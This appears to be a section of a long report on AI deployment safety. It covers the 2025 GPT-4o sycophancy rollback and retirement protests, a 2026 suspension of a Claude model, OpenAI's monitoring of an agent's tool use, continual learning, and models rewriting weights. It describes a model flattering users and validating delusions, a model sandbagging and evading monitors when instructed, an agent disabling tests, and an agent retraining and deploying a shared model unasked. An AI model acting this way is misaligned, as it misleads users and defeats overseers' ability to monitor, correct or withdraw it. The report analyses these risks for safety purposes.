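In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the model praised almost any idea uncritically and even supported delusions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default personality could not suit the roughly 500 million people who used ChatGPT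 each week.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI spent the following two days watching usage and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear the model was behaving badly. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The bad version was therefore in wide use for about four days.

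A company can change a system prompt quickly, but this only instructs the same model to behave differently. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint replaces the weights, which removes the tendency itself, as long as the company has kept that checkpoint and knows how it behaves.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked like an improvement but had combined badly. They included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each response on several signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and well liked, and gives each signal a weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

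An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the flattering answer wins when

$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.9(1-w) + 0.4w,$$

which happens once $w$ exceeds 0.375. Three changes that each add 0.15 to the weight of approval would pass a separate test, and so would any two of them together. All three would bring the weight to 0.45, and training would start to favour flattery.

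OpenAI's tests before release had missed the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back based only on their impressions. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

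The trial with users was a particularly weak check. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well. Cursor argues that complaints from real users expose a model's cheating, but the users in this trial were pleased, and the fault became plain only after the full release.

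OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception or flattery as a reason to block a release, even without firm numbers. It also said it would announce small updates, which it hadn't done in April because it expected the change to be subtle.

The rollback couldn't undo what the model had already told people, and it may not have removed all of that model's influence on ChatGPT. Two weeks earlier, ChatGPT had begun to draw on users' past conversations, so the restored model could still have used flattering replies from those four days. OpenAI has found that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

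### Protests against the retirement of GPT-4o

Customers welcomed the return of the earlier version of GPT-4o, but many fought OpenAI's attempt to retire the model altogether. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without notice (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Old conversations opened in the new model. Users protested on Reddit, and some cancelled their subscriptions (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it again, with a promise of "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

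OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days' notice. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day by then, though in a service with hundreds of millions of users that could still have been hundreds of thousands of people. The share was low partly because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The last fixed versions for programmers are due to be withdrawn on 14 January 2027, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The full withdrawal will then have taken more than 17 months from OpenAI's first attempt.

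Two studies examined the reasons for the Keep4o protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found that about 27% expressed a relationship with the model, such as companionship. Others said that their work depended on it, or that paying customers should be able to choose. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort 61,846 posts by theme. Users wrote about whether the replacement was adequate as well as their attachment to the original, and many wanted a say in how companies retire models. Both studies cover people who joined the campaign, so they can't show how common these feelings were among users in general.

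The protest matters for safety because OpenAI had reasons to retire GPT-4o. According to Wu, OpenAI considered GPT-5 an improvement partly because it led to less unhealthy emotional reliance. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote in November 2025 that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. This can happen even if the model has no plan to survive. Training on user approval favours the qualities that users will miss, so learning from experience can make a model harder to retire even while its weights stay on the company's servers.

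Users delayed OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o but didn't prevent it. OpenAI also adopted a less drastic measure. From September 2025, its service could switch models partway through a conversation that turned to sensitive or emotional subjects, regardless of which model the user had picked. Critics complained about this, but it let OpenAI keep GPT-4o available while removing it from the conversations where it was most likely to do harm.

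The delay in this case did limited damage because the danger of GPT-4o was gradual and disputed. A company facing an urgent threat would probably withdraw a model despite protests. A fault that harms a few people and pleases many others is more likely to remain, because the people who like it will be the ones who protest its removal.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 stayed on the market for three days before the US government intervened.

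| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic | Released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time | Commerce Department | Ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence |
| 12 June, 9:59 pm | Anthropic | Cut off Fable 5 for programmers, as part of suspending both models for everyone |
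| 26 June | Commerce Department | Allowed Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce Department | Lifted the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic | Restored Fable 5 on its own services |

The government ordered restrictions on the models, and Anthropic chose to switch them off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* describes the order, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available.

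One letter ended access to Fable 5, a leading model, throughout the world within an evening, though accounts of the timing differ. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent "hi" to the model about once a minute. It answered until shortly before 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, when the service returned an error and suggested using Claude Opus 4.8. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, which is hard to reconcile with Willison's log unless the 90 minutes began later in the evening.

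Lutnick's letter gave no reason. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and hosts its models. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the concerns more than the flaw itself.

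Anthropic thought the suspension was disproportionate. It later tested the Amazon findings on other models, and every one it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the series Cursor had built on, and Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If those tests are right, the suspension kept very little from attackers, because the other models stayed online. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal to gain from that result.

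The government still had a reasonable case. Officials can't know within hours how serious a possible flaw is, and a hosted model can be stopped first and studied afterwards. The loss of Fable 5 lasted eighteen days, but the damage from a serious attack might have been permanent. However, the order went far beyond the suspected danger, and its timing made people doubt the motives behind it. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought limits on their use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the process set out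 in law.

To end the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The department therefore used powers meant for exports to judge whether a commercial model was fit for release. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that those powers fit poorly, since the weights never left the United States and customers abroad received only the model's output.

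Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their work had to find a substitute overnight. Chandrakant Agrawal, who runs the Indian software company AppSquadz, told NDTV that such customers lose whole business processes along with an AI feature, and should spread their work across several suppliers. That is sensible for each business, but it could weaken the control that hosting provides, because a customer worried about losing access may choose a model that nobody can switch off.

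### Monitoring Astra's use of tools

A company can't withdraw a faulty model until it knows about the fault, and most customers never report what an agent did on their computers. OpenAI helps fill that gap by automatically monitoring all use outside the company in which GPT-6 Astra calls tools. A tool call might run a program, send an email or change a file, so a mistake there can have effects beyond the conversation. OpenAI says the monitoring takes significant computing power and works like the system it uses for its own staff.

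Only a host can monitor a model across all customers. It sees the model's full chain of thought, which customers don't, and it can compare millions of sessions. A monitor might catch a habit such as disabling failing tests, which any single customer would take for a one-off mistake. OpenAI also trained Astra so that the company can make it refuse more readily for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The company can therefore restrict one user without changing the service for others.

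The monitoring is weakest against a model that tries to avoid it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and on some sabotage tasks it sometimes escaped OpenAI's internal monitors. Because OpenAI gave it those instructions, the results don't show that Astra would do this on its own. But deliberate sabotage would also be the hardest fault to notice by other means, so a company that relied on monitoring to decide when to withdraw a model might get no warning.

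### Harm before the fault comes to light

Even a perfect rollback comes after some harm. Let $r$ be the share of sessions in which a faulty model does damage, $V$ the number of sessions a day, $n$ the number of harmful cases that occur before the company notices, and $t$ the days it then takes to decide and complete the rollback. The total number of cases is roughly

$$n + rVt.$$

Suppose a service has 100 million sessions a day and one in 100,000 goes wrong, which makes 1,000 cases a day. If the company notices the problem after 50 cases, it will notice within about an hour, but a response that takes two days will let another 2,000 cases happen. If the company had first released the model to 1% of its users, it would have taken five days to notice, and 20 more cases would have happened during the response, for a total of 70.

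A gradual release therefore helps a great deal when $n$ is small. It did not help with GPT-4o because OpenAI measured whether the trial users were pleased, which would not have revealed the fault however many users took part. It also can't help much when a single case is a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack had ended a week before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, so even an instant shutdown then could not have stopped it.

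### Copies beyond the developer's reach

The Hugging Face attack came from agents that OpenAI was testing, and withdrawing a product may not stop such internal use. Customers lose access, but the company's own staff and agents may continue to use the model, often with fewer filters and access to more sensitive systems. For Astra, OpenAI put internal use under stricter isolation, encrypted the checkpoints, monitored every session in full, and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it. These controls are substantial, but the company has to enforce them on itself, even though they hinder its research somewhat. In the Fable 5 case, the government's order applied inside the company only because some of its employees were foreign.

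Companies other than the developers also offer the leading models. Customers can use Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). In June those three companies' customers also lost access to Fable 5, and *Fable's return and fallout* notes that they got it back somewhat later than Anthropic's own customers did. Fully withdrawing a model therefore requires several companies to act. This worked when the government was threatening penalties, but it might work less well if Anthropic wanted to remove a model over a fault that a partner thought minor, since Amazon and Google already set their own retirement dates for Claude.

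If someone stole a model's weights, they could run it without the classifiers, logs or monitoring, and the developer couldn't update or delete the copy. The same would be true if a model managed to copy itself to outside computers. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #192* in October that security testers had got into Anthropic's internal Slack through weaknesses in other companies' software. That is far from stealing weights, but it shows that even a safety-minded developer's security depends partly on its suppliers. OpenAI's encryption of Astra's checkpoints helps protect stored copies from theft, but servers still have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so that step also needs protection.

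Competitors can copy some of a model's ability without stealing the model, by training on its replies, which is called distillation. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* summarises reports that concern about distillation may have contributed to the government's restrictions on Mythos. Anthropic's classifiers block attempts at distillation, but suspending a model doesn't take back the replies competitors have already collected.

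### Open weights and the case for them

A developer that publishes a model's weights deliberately gives up the ability to recall copies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the leading closed models by about four months. A company that restricts a hosted model to keep some ability away from attackers can therefore expect a similar model to be available for anyone to download a few months later. Defenders can use that time to repair software before the ability spreads. But the estimate is an average across many skills, and for a particular dangerous skill the gap may be longer or may already have closed, as Anthropic's test with Kimi K2.7 suggests.

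If GPT-4o had been an open model, no one could have rolled back the April 2025 update for everyone, as the Marketing AI Institute pointed out at the time. Each person running the model would have had to go back to an older copy themselves. Many would never have heard that the update made the model too flattering, and some would have preferred it that way.

People who favour open release have good replies, several of which the Fable 5 suspension strengthened. Business Standard quotes Ashish Tandon, who runs the security company Indusface, on how quickly a technology that people had paid for and relied on disappeared. A downloaded model can't disappear because of a dispute between a company and its government, and nobody can secretly weaken it for customers who work on competing products. It also stays exactly as its user tested it. By contrast, from December 2026 Google will send requests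 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model, which may answer differently.

Open models also let outsiders check safety claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured serial depth on Gemma 3, and Tang and colleagues studied subliminal learning in Pythia and OLMo, all downloadable models. Because Astra is closed, outsiders are still arguing about how many loops it runs. The final version of GPT-4o is no longer in ChatGPT, and Wu notes that OpenAI never offered programmers a fixed copy of it, so independent researchers can no longer examine the model that many people protested over.

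Another argument is that releasing a model adds little harm if older models and ordinary tools can already do the same dangerous things, and that defenders gain from the release as well as attackers. Anthropic made much the same argument for Fable 5. The argument is strong for models well behind the leaders but weaker for the most capable ones, whose release might give everyone some new ability for the first time. Some developers seem to be making this distinction themselves. Alibaba, which has published many of its Qwen models, withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max in November.

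Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, and the benefits of inspection and independence can usually wait a few months, so a developer could run a new model as a hosted service first and publish the weights once the worst faults had come to light. OpenAI needed four days of general use to discover what was wrong with GPT-4o, so a delay of a few months would have caught it. The delay would do less about misuse, because a dangerous ability may still be dangerous when the weights are published and anyone can download them.

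## Models whose weights keep changing after release

OpenAI could undo its GPT-4o update within about a day because it had one version to replace and one earlier version it trusted. A model that keeps learning from its work may have a new version every few hours, and a company may run a different version for each customer. This makes testing and rollback harder, to a degree that depends on who receives each change and whether anyone examines it first.

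### What Silver and Sutton propose

The best-known argument for learning from experience is Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect the most useful human text to run out soon, and point out that it can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. An agent that learns from its own actions avoids both problems, since it produces better data as it improves. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a program that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs. The argument extends Sutton's 2019 view that people tend to build their own intuitions into algorithms, but systems that learn with a lot of computing power win in the end (summarized in The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*).

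Silver and Sutton describe an agent that works in one long stream of experience instead of separate conversations. A health assistant, for example, could track someone's sleep and activity through a wearable device for months and adjust its advice. Its rewards would come from measured results, such as resting heart rate, instead of an expert's judgment of the advice. It would plan by predicting how its actions would affect the world and keep correcting those predictions.

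Silver and Sutton's proposal does not strictly require weights that change after release, because they define reinforcement learning broadly enough to include an agent that adapts only through its context. An assistant with frozen weights and a good memory could go some way towards what they propose, with the risks of memory instead of those of retraining. But a model probably could not absorb as much experience as they expect unless its weights changed, either before or after release.

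They also discuss how an agent that pursues measured results could keep to what its user wants. Their suggestion is a reward that adapts. A neural network would choose and combine the measurements according to the user's goal, and the user's satisfaction would then adjust that choice. Suppose a user asks to get fitter, and the reward combines a score for steps with one for sleep, each between 0 and 1:

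$$R = 0.8 \times \text{steps} + 0.2 \times \text{sleep}.$$

A punishing plan that scores 0.9 for steps and 0.3 for sleep earns 0.78. A gentler plan that scores 0.6 and 0.8 earns 0.64, so the agent recommends the punishing one. The user reports exhaustion, and the system changes the multipliers for steps and sleep from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6. The punishing plan now earns 0.54 and the gentler one 0.72, so the agent switches to the gentler plan. In this way, Silver and Sutton argue, a little human feedback could steer a great deal of learning and correct misalignment along the way.

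The correction works in this example because exhaustion is unpleasant and the user notices it within days. Like Cursor's reliance on user complaints, it would miss a fault the user enjoys, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

Silver and Sutton think it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for thought, and suggest that a self-learning system could discover more efficient ones, including computations on continuous numbers. They present this as a gain in ability, but it would be a serious loss for anyone who monitors a model's chain of thought. Silver has since started a company, Ineffable Intelligence. Sequoia Capital, an investor, describes the company's method in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as reinforcement learning with no pre-training and no human data. Such an agent, like AlphaZero, would have nothing to keep its reasoning readable.

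### One complaint under four arrangements

Silver and Sutton write about experience in general, but how a model is updated matters more for safety. Suppose a company runs a support assistant for many online shops. It tells one shop's customer that returns close after 14 days, when that shop allows 30, and the customer complains. The company could use the complaint to change the model's weights in four ways.

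With tested batches, the company stores the complaint along with thousands of others, trains a new version on all of them, tests it, and then releases it to every shop. This is the usual way of improving a hosted model, and Cursor's five-hour cycle for Composer is a very fast example. Importantly, there is a finished version that stays the same while somebody tests it.

With continuous central updates, the complaint changes the shared weights within minutes, and the next person to use the assistant, perhaps at a different shop, gets a slightly different model that nobody decided to release. If the customer was wrong about the 30 days, the error spreads to every shop just as fast. The Lawfare analysis mentioned earlier found no AI lab that had released a general-purpose model that updates this way.

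If each customer has separate weights, only that shop's version learns from the complaint. Several companies already let customers upload examples and receive a model adapted to them. This is practical partly because of LoRA, the add-on method described earlier. For a weight table of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds 16.8 million numbers, the add-on can be two tables of 4,096 by 8, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. The company can keep one copy of the large model and swap in the right add-on for each request.

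The last arrangement is test-time training, in which the weights change during a task. The software trains the model on what it has just read, so later replies draw on the updated weights as well as the context. When the conversation ends, the software can discard or keep the changes. As far as developers have disclosed, this is still mainly a research method.

Companies can combine these arrangements. A separate version for each customer may learn in weekly batches, with a test before each release, or continuously, with no test.

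### Trajectory's platform for customer feedback

The start-up Trajectory sells the customer-specific kind of learning. According to Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026), it adapts an open model to one client company and periodically retrains it on failures from daily use. The founders, who worked at Google DeepMind and Apple, want to extend the approach that AI coding tools use to fields where success is harder to measure than whether a program runs.

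By November 2026 Trajectory had 18 employees and a valuation of $300 million. It had just raised $45 million, according to UA.News' *Trajectory raises $45M in Series A round*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, and Rogo, which makes them for financial analysts, train open models on its platform. Lawyers, doctors and other specialists can set the criteria for a good answer. Trajectory's competitors include Thinking Machines Lab and Prime Intellect, so this approach probably doesn't depend on one company's success.

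Another client, Decagon, makes customer-service assistants. Infobae reports that Trajectory's system reviews conversations that the assistant had to hand over to a human employee and trains the model to avoid similar failures. If a handover counts as a failure, though, the model can improve its score by solving more problems or by becoming slower to offer a human. Composer's habit of asking questions instead of making risky edits arose from a similar gap in scoring. A client would notice if customers complained that they couldn't reach a person, but some would give up without complaining. Counting unresolved conversations as failures too would close part of the gap, if the company could recognise them.

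Michael Elabd, one of Trajectory's founders, told TechCrunch that human involvement makes this approach safer than fully autonomous self-improvement. That is plausible, but being safer than fully autonomous self-improvement is a low standard. An expert who defines what makes a good contract review influences what the model learns about contracts. The same training can also change how the model responds to unrelated requests, and the expert has no reason to check those responses.

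### How much safety training survives an update

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse a model gets at refusing harmful requests when it learns a customer's task, and tested ways to prevent this. They treat the loss of safe behaviour as a case of catastrophic forgetting.

They first trained small open models on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that sounded harmful. They then fine-tuned each model on harmless data of the kind a customer might upload, such as 5,000 school maths problems, 5,000 sentences from film reviews or 10,000 programming tasks. Finally, they sent each model requests from three standard collections of harmful prompts and had another model judge the answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded with Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta with 7 billion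 weights.

| Training method | After maths | After film reviews | After programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 |
| Penalty for changing the weights that mattered most for safety (EWC) | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 |
| Penalty for moving away from the old model's internal state (LwF) | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Replay of stored safety examples with the old model's output (DER) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

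Training on the equivalent of a week's maths homework made the model answer two-thirds of the harmful requests. Training on film reviews did much less damage. Both kinds of data look harmless, so a company can't predict how much safety a model will lose by checking whether the data looks dangerous.

DER, or Dark Experience Replay, did best overall. Before the update, the company stores a small set of harmful requests together with the scores that the safe model gives to each possible next token. In this experiment, the set was 5% of the size of the customer's data, or 250 requests for the maths problems. Training then minimises

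$$\text{error on the customer's examples} + \lambda\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2,$$

where $z$ stands for the stored scores for request $x$, $f_\theta(x)$ for the scores that the updated model gives to the same request, and $\lambda$ for how much the second part matters. The first part pulls the model towards the customer's task, while the second stops it from responding differently to the stored requests. A company that builds on someone else's open model can use this method too, because it needs only a list of harmful requests and a run of the original model.

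The protection only slightly reduced the maths skill the customer wanted, with success on new maths problems falling from 24.8% after ordinary fine-tuning to 22.0% with DER. It also held when the researchers made one in ten of the customer's examples harmful. Harmful requests then succeeded 76.7% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on maths and 2.3% with DER. When three in ten examples were harmful, such requests still succeeded only 4.8% of the time with DER. With LwF, they succeeded 55.6% of the time when just two in ten were harmful. DER's main drawback was excessive caution. With one in ten examples harmful, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, against 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

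These results are encouraging for per-customer weights, but Alssum and colleagues tested only a single update to models with 2 to 7 billion weights. If daily updates each added half a percentage point, the rate of harmful answers would reach 15% after a month. The increases may not accumulate this way, because DER can compare every new version with the same stored scores. The stored examples also cover only one kind of safe behaviour, so they would not keep a coding agent from disabling tests or a support assistant from misleading customers unless someone added examples of those faults.

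### Testing 10,000 versions a day

Preserving safety is one problem, and checking that it worked is another. Suppose a company has 10,000 customers, each with its own version of the model, and updates every version daily. In 30 days it produces

$$10{,}000 \times 30 = 300{,}000$$

checkpoints, each with different weights. A company that updated one shared model daily would produce 30.

Some tests are cheap enough to run on every version. If the company sends each version ten harmful requests and blocks any version that answers three or more, it will catch 99.6% of versions as badly damaged as the one that learned maths by ordinary fine-tuning. If healthy versions answer 0.5% of such requests, it will wrongly block only about four of the 300,000. Both figures assume that the answers are independent. The three million short requests would cost about $30,000 for the month at one cent each.

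Rare faults are far more expensive to find. To be fairly sure of seeing a one-in-1,000 fault, a tester needs 3,000 sessions per checkpoint. For 300,000 checkpoints, that would take 900 million sessions a month. At one cent each, they would cost $9 million, or $900 per customer. Testing the 30 versions of a shared model to the same standard would cost $900 in total. Sessions with long agent tasks could easily cost a hundred times as much.

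The company could test a sample instead. If it picks 100 of the 10,000 versions at random each day and one customer's version goes wrong at the start of the month, the chance of picking that version at least once in 30 days is $1 - 0.99^{30}$, or 26%. A sample gives more evidence about the training method than about any one customer's model. With a limited budget, the company might do better to test most heavily the versions whose weights or training data changed most that day, although a small change can have large effects.

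Rollback also becomes more complicated. Suppose the company discovers on day 20 that its scoring rule has been faulty since day 8. It can restore the day 7 version of a shared model, but with separate models it has to restore 10,000 versions, and each customer loses 13 days of improvements along with the fault. Storage isn't much of an obstacle. Full copies of a model with 27 billion weights, stored at two bytes per weight, would take about 16 petabytes for the month, but add-ons of 0.4% of that size would need only about 65 terabytes.

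This calculation doesn't apply to test-time training, because a version of the model may exist for only a few minutes. The company can test the starting weights and the updating method on sample tasks, but not the weights that a particular customer's task will produce. It would have to limit how much the weights can change during a task, or monitor what the model does.

### Models that write changes to weights

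In all these arrangements, a training program works out the new weights from data. A language model can also choose them itself, as Rikiya Takehi of MIT and colleagues showed in a blog post published on 2 November 2026. In their experiments, GPT-6 Astra read and changed the weights of much smaller networks. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication attempt with Claude, summarises the study. In one experiment, Takehi's team gave Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, an Alibaba model with 0.8 billion weights that tended to repeat itself until it ran out of tokens. Astra could run the model 50 times on maths problems. It traced the repetition to one pattern that two layers were writing into the model's internal state, and weakened that pattern by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

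The gain depends heavily on the test conditions. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) tested the same edited model with different settings and a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer, and the score rose only from 15.6% to 24.0%. The unedited model scored 41.0% under the same protocol with its written reasoning switched off, so Astra repaired a fault that a user could have mostly avoided by changing a setting. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from the Rio Times' automated newsroom, adds that Astra could not improve Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself.

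Another limit is that the edited models were thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to the Hindustan Times. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a test in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse with 3,457. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved in the work, told the Hindustan Times that Astra had probably learned the method from earlier experiments by people.

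Two weeks later, a team led from the University of Illinois reported that a model could edit its own weights (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*). The team gave Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights, a copy of those weights and its marked answers to practice maths problems. The model could write programs that changed the copy, and had 20 runs to test the result or inspect its internal state. The software blocked ordinary training. It tested a proposed edit once on problems the model could not see, and the model then decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit.

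In eight such sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, another raised it by 4.0 points, and the third made no significant difference. The best edit changed one setting by the same amount in every layer that uses a simplified form of attention. The model then ran out of tokens less often, so much of the gain, as with Astra's edit, came from the model finishing more of its answers.

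Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. Fan and colleagues emphasise that the model in use only improved over the sessions, but three unrelated gains would come out in ascending order one time in six by chance. The experiment shows that a model can find a useful change to itself, but not the repeated self-improvement that worries people most, in which each version produces a better successor.

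Smaller models in the same family did badly. The 9-billion-weight version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero, and the 4-billion-weight version broke itself in every test and withdrew its edits only at the end. Even the largest model made unnecessary changes. In a separate task, the researchers overwrote part of one layer in a copy of the model with noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. They told the undamaged model only that some numbers in the copy were wrong. It found the damaged table of weights and limited the extreme values there, but it also changed 19 other tables. The repaired copy scored 33.0%. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged table, the copy scored 55.0%, against 58.5% for the undamaged model. The model's own tests had shown an improvement, but they did not show that most of its changes were harmful.

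*Self-WSP* (2026) reports larger gains from weaker starting points, with one model's score on a set of school maths problems rising from 11.8% to 61.0% after it edited itself. Some edits were tiny, including one that changed two numbers and raised the score on harder problems by 6.8 points. Each edit is a short program that people can read, compare and undo, which Fan and colleagues argue makes such edits easy to control. But knowing which two numbers changed tells a reader very little about how the model will behave. *Self-WSP* also describes one case in which the model's explanation of an edit did not match where the edit's number had come from. Someone who relied on the explanations to approve edits could therefore approve one they had misunderstood.

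Fan and colleagues tested whether the edited model solved problems but did not report whether it still refused harmful requests. They recommend that people evaluate every self-made model for safety and confirm it before use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, goes further and advises that production systems treat changes to an agent's own weights as out of scope.

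An agent may retrain a model without anyone asking it to. Irregular, an AI security company, set up a system in which one open model ran both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reports that the agent, asked only to fix the application's wrong answers, retrained the shared model and deployed the new version. The change affected the application and every later copy of the agent. In further experiments, similar retraining caused a model to reproduce sensitive information and to stop refusing something it had learned to refuse.

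Irregular designed the test conditions, and an agent could deploy a retrained model only if it had the weights, training tools and permission to deploy. Agents were less likely to retrain the model when the application had an obvious fix elsewhere, and capable agents proposed retraining more reliably than they completed it. But companies that run their own open models could easily grant all three, because each is useful for ordinary maintenance. Irregular recommends separate controls on whether an agent may change the model and on who approves the result. When a developer hosts its own model, the customer's agent never has the weights, so this danger concerns the developer's own agents and anyone who runs an open model.

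An edit's effect on the reassurances depends mainly on how it reaches users, whether it comes from a training program or from the model itself. Fan and colleagues' procedure would amount to tested batches if a person had to approve each edit, and to continuous central updates if the model could approve its own edits.

### The five reassurances under each arrangement

The table assumes an ordinary, company-hosted transformer that writes out its reasoning as text. "Holds" means that the arrangement leaves unchanged the fact that supports the reassurance, even if something else has already weakened that fact.

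| Reassurance | Tested batches | Continuous central updates | Separate weights per customer | Updates during a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded computation per forward pass | Holds, because training changes the weights but adds no layers | Holds if each run finishes on the weights it started with | Holds, because every version has the same number of layers | Weakened or lost, because weights can carry unread results from one pass to the next |
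| Finite context | Holds within a task, because new lessons arrive only with the next release | Weakened, because what happened in one window can soon influence the next through the weights | Weakened over time, because the customer's version learns things that would otherwise have to fit in the window | Lost as a limit on memory, because the weights can keep what has dropped out of the window |
| Stateless sessions | Holds between releases, because all sessions start from the same weights | Lost, because one user's session changes the model that strangers use next | Lost within a customer's account, but holds between customers if the company keeps their data apart | Holds only if the software discards the changes after each task |
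| Developer-controlled training data | Weakened, because users and agents produce the data, although the company can filter it before training | Mostly lost, because only automatic filters can act before the model learns | Weakened further, because the customer supplies the data and may set the scoring | Lost, because the task supplies the data, including any text by strangers that the model reads |
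| Central hosting | Holds, because the company can restore one tested version for everyone | Weakened, because the company can restore an old copy but has to work out when the fault began | Weakened, because the company has thousands of versions to check and restore, and lost if customers run their own copies | Weakened, because the company can discard the changes but may no longer have the version that did the harm |

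## Product decisions and paradigm shifts as causes of loss

Continuous updating would weaken most of these reassurances at once, but it is still hypothetical for general-purpose models. Companies have already weakened these reassurances one by one, usually to make a product cheaper or more useful. Judging by that record, ordinary product decisions look like a bigger threat to them than a new way of learning.

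### What weakened each property so far

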